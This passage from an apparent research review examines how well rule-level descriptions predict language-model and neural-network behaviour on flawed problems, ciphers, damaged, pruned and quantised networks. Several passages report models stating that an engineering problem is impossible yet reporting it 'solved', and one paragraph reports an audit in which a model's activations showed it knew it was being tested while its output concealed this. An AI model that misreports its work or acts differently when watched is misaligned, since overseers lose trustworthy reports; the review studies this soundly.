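The organisers tried two simple methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, where guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used the model's activations at the end of the problem reached 58 per cent accuracy, with a reported spread of 7.5 points, so its result is barely distinguishable from chance. One that used signs of uncertainty while the model wrote out its reasoning reached 69 per cent, with a spread of about 10 points. These are the best results from several kinds of classifier, so they probably overstate the methods' accuracy somewhat. The proposal scheduled the competition's final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

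A winning program will not necessarily be evidence for mechanistic accounts, because the rules let teams use anything from internal activations to the probabilities of the model's words, and neither of the two simple methods traces a mechanism. The organisers also leave out cases where the model's success is unreliable or the changes have no consistent effect, so the test will be easier than judging every answer. To support a rule-level description, a team would have to use it to make the predictions and show that they were more accurate than predictions based on the model's uncertainty alone.

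### How far these accounts reach in current models

Name completion in GPT-2 small and price comparison in an eight-billion-weight model are tiny parts of what language models can do. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between models' abilities and people's understanding of how they work, and warn that it may widen as models grow. No published algorithm covers the general behaviour of a leading model as the bracket rule covers that of a small network, so researchers cannot compare the overall fidelity of such an algorithm on typical and degraded input.

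Two of the leading research groups have moved away from trying to produce complete accounts of how models work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) favours solving specific safety problems over ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on work that is likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

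One reason for the change is a growing need for evidence from inside the models. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text can miss more of what leads to an answer. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents of misbehaviour by its models. These investigations explain an action after the fact, and the explanation becomes a prediction only if researchers state which other situations should produce the same action and then test them.

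Much of the newer work translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reconstruction is harder when the description loses important information. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

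Unlike the rules in a program for name completion, these descriptions concern the model's state at one point in one text and don't predict what it will do with another. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Like counterfactual simulation, such monitors examine each case as it happens, which may be more achievable than stating a rule in advance that covers every case.

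There is also some evidence that the parts of large models are easier to understand than researchers had thought. In a preliminary analysis, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a unit's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. That would make single units much more like symbols than Smolensky expected, since he assumed that a concept is usually a pattern across many units. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the analysis in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers it important but some of the reactions exaggerated, and does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

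Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each unit responds to does not provide a rule for the model's behaviour. The arithmetic units that Nikankin and colleagues found are each easy to describe, but the model's answer also depends on how strongly each one contributes. An unfamiliar problem can change their relative contributions without changing what any unit responds to.

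## Language models given flawed or improbable problems

Researchers can test whether the textbook procedure for a task predicts a language model's answers even if they haven't traced the model's internal mechanism. The procedure for a school arithmetic problem is to work out which operations the problem requires and carry them out, and for a simple cipher it is to shift every letter by a fixed amount. The researchers give the model flawed or unusual problems and compare its answers with the ones the procedure produces.

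This evidence shows whether and where a model's outputs depart from the procedure, but not how the model gets its answers. A model may reach a right answer through many partial shortcuts, as with the arithmetic units that Nikankin and colleagues found, or reach a wrong one by misreading the question and then applying a sound procedure. The reasoning a model writes out is also output, and may omit things that influenced the answer.

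### Missing premises

Suppose a problem says that James runs three sprints three times a week and asks how many metres he runs in total, but doesn't give the length of a sprint. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems using the set of answers F(*P*, *Q*) that follow logically from premises *P* and resolve question *Q*. Removing one premise leaves *P*′, and the result is a missing-premise problem if

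|F(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |F(*P*′, *Q*)| ≠ 1,

where the bars count the answers. The original premises fix exactly one answer and the remaining ones do not.

The researchers built four sets of flawed questions. Fifty questions ask for the value of a formula with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). Another 300 pair a story with a question that doesn't match it, such as a story about Paco's cookies followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. The other two sets contain 582 school problems and 58 competition problems, each with a necessary premise removed. A response counted as an abstention if the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the responses.

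| Model | Undefined variables | Wrong question | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o1 | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 76.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% |

The textbook procedure gives no answer to these questions, but we can extend it to "solve the problem if the information determines an answer, and otherwise say that it doesn't". On flawed questions, the extended procedure's fidelity equals the abstention rate, so it describes GPT-4o well when the question doesn't match the story and badly when a competition problem lacks a premise.

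All the models in the table except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Fan and colleagues concluded that reasoning models handle missing premises worse than ordinary models. Most of the reasoning models they tested did, but o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets.

DeepSeek-R1 often detected that information was missing but answered anyway. On the school problems, 95.5 per cent of its responses expressed doubt about whether the question could be solved, and the doubt first appeared, on average, in the second step. But the model abstained on only 16.5 per cent. Its responses averaged 3,246 tokens on the flawed problems, compared with 1,226 on the complete ones. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", it produced thousands of tokens before answering 2.

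The abstention rate doesn't show which numbers the models gave when they guessed. If a model usually filled the gap with the same plausible value, such as 100 metres for a sprint, a description that included this default could predict its answers. If the values varied from run to run, the description would have to give a distribution of answers instead.

### Contradictory engineering problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models, including several released in 2026, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had a changed value or assumption that made the situation impossible. They used two independent numerical methods to check every answer and confirm every flaw. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but the model had to end its reply with the status "solved"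 or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it withheld a required answer.

In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads make the left end rise by 3.49 millimetres, and the valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this. The flawed version changes the reading to 2.84 millimetres down. Four models responded in four ways:

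- GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed it out too, but then ignored the gauge, solved the rest of the problem and reported "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading as a starting point for its calculation.

GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Among the other models, those that solved more valid problems did not reliably reject more flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. When gpt-oss-120b rejected a problem, it mostly objected to the amount of calculation, but 275 of the 279 rejections by all the other models named the actual flaw.

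Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems they received. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported it as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but in five of the 11 cases it appeared only in the prose, so software that read only the structured answer would miss it.

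Yang and Wang also gave each of the same three models 20 simpler, single-topic problems with missing, contradictory or impossible data, or some other false premise. The models failed to reject the problem in 23 of 60 cases (38 per cent), compared with 13 per cent for the harder problems. In 11 of those 23 cases, the models stated the flaw but did not reject the problem.

### Guessing, repairing and declining

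Smolensky's circuit network must output a change for every quantity, so when the information is contradictory it settles on an answer that breaks as few equations as possible. The language models' repaired answers look similar, since a model that ignores the gauge contradicts only that one reading and satisfies the loads, the dimensions and the laws of mechanics. This resemblance is only weak evidence that the model works by soft constraints, because a symbolic program could return the same numbers by dropping one given value at a time until the rest were consistent.

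Language models can also decline to answer, and how often they do so depends partly on training. Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning favours long attempts when it rewards only correct answers in the right format. After they trained a small model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, it declined less often on flawed school problems, which were not in that training. If 50 examples can change how often a model guesses, whether it guesses or declines is weak evidence about whether it contains rules.

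The answer format also affects the results. Yang and Wang later replaced the answer option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. In runs made over the same period, Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 flawed problems with the original format and all 30 with the new one, while Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. But the new format reduced the number of valid problems solved, from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

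A fair test of the extended procedure must therefore count the pairs in which a model both solves the valid version and rejects the flawed one. That count rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from 8 to 19 for Opus 4.8, and fell from 26 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5. The textbook procedure stayed the same, so these changes in how well it described the models came from the wording of the form. The new wording may have prompted the models to check for flaws as well as report them.

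Declining correctly also requires recognising when an answer is undetermined. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that whether an answer is determined depends on which rules a system considers possible. For example, the number after 2 and 4 must be 6 if the rule is to add a constant, but it could be 6 or 8 if doubling is also allowed. In their experiment, networks learned a wave pattern from examples and then had to predict it far from those examples. A model that recovered the exact rule could show that the training data determined the answers to 56.3 per cent of the distant queries. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to these queries, while methods that treat distance from the training data as uncertainty rated those queries the most doubtful.

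Rocha and colleagues conclude that only a system committed to an exact rule can reliably detect whether its answers are right. That may be true for gaps in training data, but many of the flaws in Yang and Wang's test are in the problem itself. A model can detect these flaws by working through the problem until a result contradicts a stated value, and the recent models usually did so.

### Irrelevant facts

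Adding an irrelevant fact to an arithmetic problem does not change the answer that the textbook procedure gives. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added such facts to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent across the models tested, which were current in 2024.

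These mistakes are useful because a simple alternative description, "turn every number in the text into an operation", predicts the particular wrong answer. It may also explain why the models did well on ordinary school problems, where almost every number is needed and the two descriptions predict the same answer. Ordinary examples couldn't distinguish the counting and nesting rules for brackets either.

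### Ciphers and probable answers

A well-posed problem with no irrelevant content can still be difficult for a language model because its answer is an unlikely piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, "gunaxvat" decodes to "thanking". Each letter is decoded separately, by the same rule, whether or not the result makes sense.

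GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of letter-shifted messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was improbable. The letter-shifting rule does not predict this difference, but an account based on training does, because a language model first learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and that training favours likely sentences.

One test used sentences that differed slightly from more likely ones. In "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", for example, "thinking" would be the more natural word. The two words differ by one letter in the cipher. A model that follows the procedure will write "thanking", so an answer of "thinking" would indicate that the model had relied more on probability than on the cipher.

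In other errors, GPT-4 replaced the correct text with the familiar saying "We are what we repeatedly do" or inserted words such as "decryption" and "code breaker", apparently because the instructions had mentioned a cipher. A description that combines the coded letters, the probability of the sentence and the wording of the instructions would predict these kinds of error. To predict an exact sentence, it would also need the strength of each influence, which the letter-shifting rule leaves out.

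Models that write out their reasoning can decode a message letter by letter and refer to the partial result before composing the answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same research group found that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. It was still more accurate, and needed fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable. Written reasoning made the decoding procedure a better description of the model, but probability still influenced its performance.

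### Valid directions and accurate orbits

In some tasks, the procedure predicts almost every typical output, yet the model behaves as though it had learned something else. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed turns that the real streets allowed and could find valid routes between new pairs of places. One could naturally describe them as following a street map.

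When the researchers then forced detours at about 1 per cent of the choices, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. Someone with an accurate map can recover from a forced turn by planning a new route from there. The map the researchers reconstructed from a model's directions contained streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations. Models trained on random journeys, which cover more unusual positions than efficient routes do, learned better maps.

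A model can also fail when the inputs stay the same and the question changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict planets' next positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation therefore described its predictions well. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance apart.

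The researchers then gave the model a small amount of further training to predict forces. This should have been easy if it had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas the researchers fitted to them were complicated, unlike Newton's, and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model had most likely learned many regularities that work for particular orbits but do not combine into one law.

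Further training alters a network, so this experiment can't rule out that the original model contained some trace of the law. It does show that the law poorly predicts how the model will use what it has learned. The route-finding result is more direct because it came from testing the models on journeys absent from their training data, without training them further.

### Consistency on easy questions

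Current models make few mistakes on easy questions, so a single try may reveal little about how reliably they follow a procedure. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions come in families of four close variants. Examples include counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

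The five best models answered correctly on a single try 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Given several tries, they succeeded on every family of problems. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent, averaging 85.8. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success was 80 percentage points.

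These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They made this selection in May and June 2026. In November, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reported that leading models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

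The test also includes tasks in which a model must follow a procedure even though other text would be more natural. Thirty-two questions require it to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning, and 52 require it to suppress its usual output. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on pictures, and mistakes in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the remaining wrong answers.

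When a model misreads a picture, the textbook procedure may fail to predict its answer even if the model follows that procedure. Suppose a model asked to count the mugs without steam detects steam above a mug that has none. If it then counts correctly, its total will be one too low. "Count the mugs without steam" still describes how the model counted, but it doesn't predict the total because the input to the counting was wrong. A description that predicted such errors would have to cover how the model reads images, which is much harder to state as a short rule.

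### Whether a better description could predict the errors

No fixed rule can match every run if a model's answers to the same question vary. Yang and Wang repeatedly tested Opus 5 on the same 30 flawed problems with the same prompt. The model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in the first three runs and 12 in a later one, so the description "it always rejects flawed problems" had a fidelity of 77, 87, 97 and 40 per cent. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model between runs or the model's behaviour varies that much without any change.

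How errors are spread across families of questions also matters. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, in 100 families of four, and gets 12 wrong, for an accuracy of 97 per cent. If all 12 errors fall in three families, the model makes no errors in the other 97, and a description might need only three exceptions. If each error falls in a different family, only 88 families are free of errors, and a short list of exceptions would miss most of the mistakes. The large gap between single-try and consistent scores in Humanity's First Exam suggests that the leading models' errors are spread over a fair number of families.

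A model's wrong answers can be easier to predict than when it will give them. In the 12 cases where the three recent models failed to reject a flawed problem, the extended textbook procedure predicts "cannot solve" and so matches none of the replies. The category "repair the faulty premise and solve the rest" matches 11. But eight of those 11 replies give the same solution to the beam problem, ignoring the gauge, so the matches count as far fewer than 11 independent successes. Yang and Wang also defined the category after reading the replies, so they would still need to test it on new kinds of flaw.

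The repair description also doesn't apply to older models. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 failures, and in 5 of those it gave numbers for the impossible situation. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 made a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. On valid problems, many errors by mid-ranked models matched known textbook shortcuts, such as applying the formula for a simpler case. These errors are among the most predictable in the study because researchers can calculate a shortcut's answer before running the model.

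Networks may also have a default output for very unfamiliar input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as input became less like the training data, outputs often moved towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a network that sorts images into categories, that answer is the frequency of each category in training. If 70 per cent of the training images were dogs, its output for an unrecognisable image would move towards a 70 per cent probability of "dog".

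Kang and colleagues traced this to internal signals that shrink as unfamiliar input passes through the layers, so that constants learned in training dominate the output. The pattern appeared across eight data sets, though not for images deliberately altered to fool a network. Seven of the data sets consisted of images, and the language model in the study classified text instead of writing it. GPT-4's mistake of producing a famous saying looks similar, since such a saying is probable even without the coded message, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

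A good description of a model's errors can go out of date quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at unfamiliar computer games whose rules the player has to discover. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported in 2026 that the models repeatedly mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris and Breakout, and acted on the wrong rules. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A description based on the earlier models' mistakes would have predicted far more failures than GPT-6 Astra had.

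## Networks with damaged parts, lower precision or less time

In the tests with flawed and improbable problems, the questions were difficult but the models ran normally. Researchers can also keep the problems well posed and familiar, and damage the network, store its weights less precisely or stop it early. The right answer is then beyond dispute, and the network's answers before the change serve as a control, so any new departure from the rule results from the change.

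A network's departure from a rule is, by itself, weak evidence that the network doesn't contain the rule, because a program that contains rules also fails when it runs short of memory or executes steps incorrectly. The kinds of error the network makes are more informative.

### A reading network with missing connections

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to turn printed words into meanings, then damaged it to compare its mistakes with those of people with deep dyslexia, a disorder that follows brain injury. People with the disorder may read "river" as "ocean" and "scandal" as "sandals".

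*Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes a network that mapped 40 written words to their meanings. The words had three or four letters and came from five categories, such as animals and foods, with eight words in each. Letter units activated a middle layer, which activated 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs". "Clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units over several rounds until the pattern settled. The undamaged network got every word right, so a list of 40 rules like "c-a-t means cat" predicted its output perfectly.

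Hinton and Shallice then removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They counted an output as a word if it was close to that word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other. Otherwise, they counted it as no response. The last column below shows the mixture of errors expected from a network that picks wrong words at random, calculated from the similarities among the 40 words.

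| Relation to the printed word | Example | Share of random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a letter only | cat → cot | 30% |
| Same category only | cat → dog | 12% |
| Both | cat → rat | 6% |
| Neither | cat → mug | 52% |

Every type of damage produced the first three kinds of error more often, relative to unrelated errors, than random choice would, except damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units.

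A list of word-to-meaning rules would not predict this mixture. If we delete the rule for "cat", the list gives no answer for that word and still gives the right answer for the other 39. A modeller could produce both kinds of error by adding two faults, one that misreads letters and one that picks a neighbouring entry from a list sorted by meaning, but the network made both kinds after damage in a single place. For all but one type of damage, it also made more errors like "rat", which is close to "cat" in both spelling and meaning, than two independent faults would produce.

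Plaut and Shallice attribute the mixture of errors to the way the network settles into a final pattern. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they produce similar initial patterns, but they need very different final ones. The network learns a broad region around each meaning, and any pattern that starts inside the region moves to that meaning. Damage shifts the boundaries, so the initial pattern for "cat" may fall in the region for "cot". Damage near the letter units produced more errors based on appearance, and damage near the meaning units produced more errors based on meaning.

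Much of the information survived even when the network gave no response. After the researchers removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network still read 40 per cent of words correctly. When it failed to respond, its output was closest to the right category 92 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. This fits Smolensky's claim that behaviour stays sensible when the rules stop predicting it. Less information survived when the researchers removed 30 per cent of the connections from the letter units. The network then read 35 per cent of words correctly, and the category was right in only 48 per cent of the failures.

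Plaut and Shallice found the same general pattern in networks with different layouts and a different training method, provided that the network could still settle after the damaged stage. Results for particular words were much less stable. When Hinton and Shallice removed connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, one network still read 75 per cent of the foods but no more than 34 per cent of any other category. A second network with different initial weights showed no such effect. The rule "it settles on a familiar word of similar spelling or meaning" therefore describes the kinds of error well, but predicting which word replaces "cat" after specific damage would require the weights.

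### Partly active symbols

Smolensky later worked on a theory that keeps symbols but lets them be partly active. *Optimization and Quantization in Gradient Symbol Systems* (Smolensky, Goldrick and Mathis, 2014) combines two parallel processes. One raises harmony by satisfying soft constraints, and the other pushes the network towards states in which each symbol is either fully present or absent. This approach became known as gradient symbolic computation. Certain states of such a network correspond exactly to structures of symbols (*Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics*, 2018), and the states between them are blends of such structures.

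An invented example shows how errors arise. Suppose a speaker is choosing the first sound of a word. The symbol for *t* has activity *a*, the symbol for *d* has activity 1 − *a*, and the harmony is

H = −(*a* − 0.7)² − *q* *a*²(1 − *a*)².

The first term favours a blend that is 70 per cent *t*. The second penalises blends, and its strength *q* grows during processing. Harmony is highest at *a* = 0.7 when *q* is 0, at about 0.80 when *q* is 1, and at about 0.97 when *q* is 10, by which time the network's state is almost entirely *t*.

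If processing stops when *q* is 1, the output is still a blend, with about a fifth of the activity on *d*. A different error can occur if the pressure grows too quickly. Once *q* passes about 4.7, a second resting point appears on the side of *d*. At *q* = 10, a network that noise has pushed below *a* = 0.45 will move towards *d* and end with an almost complete wrong symbol. Increasing the pressure more slowly gives the network time to recover first, much as slow cooling helps the circuit network.

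This account covers two kinds of speech error that a grammar of all-or-nothing symbols leaves out. People sometimes replace one sound cleanly with another, but instruments also record errors that combine the intended sound with the intruding one. Smolensky and colleagues applied the theory to the production of speech sounds, using such measurements as the human evidence and simulations to test the theory. In a talk abstract, Smolensky describes the aim as uniting theories of competence based on discrete structures with theories of performance based on degrees of activity.

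In *Transient blend states and discrete agreement-driven errors in sentence production*, Goldrick, Brehm and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to sentences. A speaker asked to repeat and complete "the key to the cabinets" may continue with "are", or may get the opening phrase wrong. The researchers thought their model made errors in the opening phrase because it represented the two noun phrases by similar patterns. They trained a new model with dissimilar patterns, and the rate of these errors fell from 9 per cent to 1 per cent, as they had predicted.

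The prediction succeeded in a simulation. The researchers left closer approximations to the probabilities of English sentences for later work, so the percentages are not a fit to human error rates. The prediction also depended on how similar the patterns were, which the grammar doesn't specify.

### What average scores hide

Companies routinely prune or quantise large networks to save money. Pruning removes weights, units or attention heads. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Developers usually judge the result by average accuracy or by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

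Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for images on which pruning changed the answer. They trained a group of unpruned image-recognition networks and a group of pruned ones, and took each group's most common answer for each image. An image counted as affected if the two answers differed, whether or not the unpruned networks were right. Pruning disproportionately harmed performance on rare examples.

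Averages easily hide such losses. If 5 per cent of images are unusual and accuracy on those falls from 70 to 50 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only one point. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out completely. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that a language model may answer different questions correctly after compression, even when its accuracy is similar. If 5 per cent of answers change from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. The correct rule has the same fidelity as before, but a description that predicted every answer of the original model, including its errors, now fails on 10 per cent of inputs.

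A similar problem affects descriptions of a model's internal features. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, found that storing the weights of Google's Gemma-2-2B in 7 bits degraded 18.7 per cent of the active features found in the full-precision model, although perplexity improved slightly. A rule for when one of those features becomes active could be accurate for the original model and wrong for the compressed version that people use. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that compression can also alter how language models refuse requests while their standard scores remain stable.

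### When other components compensate

Predictions based on a mechanism can also overestimate damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, so these models had not been explicitly trained to cope with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair on ordinary text. They found it for many attention heads in later layers, but the repair was imperfect, and removing a head usually still had a small effect on the output.

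In the name-completion task, the network partly compensates for the loss of the name-mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, although the three-step algorithm suggests it would fail without them. Other heads normally lower the score of a name that the model already favours, and they subtract less when the name movers contribute less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that two such heads accounted for 39 per cent of this self-repair in GPT-2 small.

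Gupta and colleagues worked out an exact account of where the damage goes:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation.

The deficit is the support for the right name that the damaged heads used to supply, and the harm is how much of that loss reaches the output. Release is the reduction in suppression, backup is the net change in all the other components, and normalisation is a correction for how the model rescales its final values. All five are changes in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

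The researchers applied this to Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. They removed a similar amount of support from each model. In a second condition, they also held selected backup heads and the suppressing heads at their normal outputs, which kept those heads from compensating.

| Model size (weights) | Deficit | Harm, normal responses | Harm, responses blocked |
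|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The smallest model compensated fully for the damage and ended up favouring the right name slightly more than before, so a prediction of harm based on the lost support would have been badly wrong. The same prediction would have been much closer for the largest model, where about two-thirds of the loss reached the output. Part of the reason is that the suppressing heads in the smallest model normally cancel an amount equal to about a quarter of its preference for the right name, so it can regain a lot when they suppress less. In the largest model, the figure is about 5 per cent.

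The pattern was similar when Gupta and colleagues stored only the name-copying heads in 4 bits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent in the largest, though not steadily. How well a small model tolerates compression is therefore weak evidence of how well a larger one will. But Gupta and colleagues deliberately did not compress the suppressing heads, which ordinary compression would also damage, and they tested only one task, using template sentences.

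These experiments measure how strongly a model favours a name, which can weaken without changing the model's answer. Self-repair may also differ on unfamiliar input, as the effects of ablation did in the bracket networks.

### Intact heads, wrong name

Checking that a mechanism's components are still present can also mislead. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways without retraining it, and tested name completion on 300 sentences. The unpruned model gave the right name the higher probability in 94.8 per cent of them.

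| What they removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads with the smallest weights | 51.4% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Random attention heads | 36.4% | 31.0% | 41.6% |
| Other units with the smallest weights | 17.7% | 33.7% | 42.2% |
| Random other units | 35.6% | 38.2% | 47.9% |

Guessing between the two names would be right about half the time. The model with 30 per cent of its smallest-weight units removed was right far less often, although all 26 attention heads in the name-completion circuit were still in place. Two of its name-mover heads still copied a name, but they copied the wrong one, John, which was the repeated name. They gave John 60 to 65 per cent of their attention and Mary 12 per cent or less.

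The short rule "output the name that occurs more than once" describes this damaged model fairly well, matching its preference in about 82 per cent of the sentences. The match falls to about 58 per cent when 70 per cent of those units are missing, because the model then has little preference either way. The decline is not graceful in Smolensky's sense, because mild damage made the model reliably wrong and heavier damage brought it back towards chance. The reversed rule comes from looking at the results, so it would need testing on new sentences.

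Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation for the reversal is doubtful because it conflicts with their own description of the method. They argue that pruning removed the largest units, which carried information about names and positions that the heads needed, but the method they describe removes the smallest. A developer checking perplexity would have noticed the damage, since it rose from 11.5 in the original model to 75 in the reversed model and 140 in a model with random heads missing. Their warning that perplexity can miss this failure rests on the reversed model scoring better than the one with random heads missing.

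The same pruned models also had to complete sentences like "the war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing 30 per cent of the smallest-weight heads reduced accuracy from 94 to 66 per cent, while removing the same share of the other units reduced it to 0.2 per cent. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the difference to the model doing most of the comparison in those other units. At 0.2 per cent accuracy, the correct rule no longer describes the model's behaviour, but the score doesn't show what description would fit better.

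### Arithmetic at low precision

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) sorted the mistakes of full-precision and quantised models on mathematics problems by the first thing that went wrong. In full-precision models, 59.6 per cent of mistakes were conceptual, such as misunderstanding what the problem required, while errors of method and of execution each made up about 13 per cent. Method and execution errors had a larger share on problems that only the quantised models failed. An earlier version of the paper counts leaving out a required step of a standard algorithm as a method error, so the textbook procedure seems to describe quantised models less well than full-precision ones.

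However, the comparison is not quite fair. The second group contains only problems that the full-precision model solved, so that model could evidently handle the concepts involved. We would expect fewer conceptual errors there whatever effect quantisation has. A better comparison would use problems that a full-precision model solves on one attempt and fails on another.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found a different kind of error in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. Under all three aggressive quantisation methods examined, the model more often reached the right answer in its written reasoning and then abandoned it. The procedure could match the steps up to that point and still mispredict the final answer. Scoring the intermediate answers separately would show how often this happens.

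Both studies report only categories of error, so they don't test how faithful a rule-level description is to the network. "Execution error" covers any slip in a calculation, but a faithful description would have to predict which wrong number the network produces.

For the bracket task, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted allows a more exact prediction. After *n* characters, one level of nesting changes the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets by 1/(*n* + 1). If the network could represent this difference only in steps of 1/128, neighbouring depths would start to merge after 127 characters, or after 63 with steps of 1/64. Each bit of precision removed from this value should halve the length at which errors begin. If errors began at the same length regardless of precision, the program would be missing something important.

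### Stopping early

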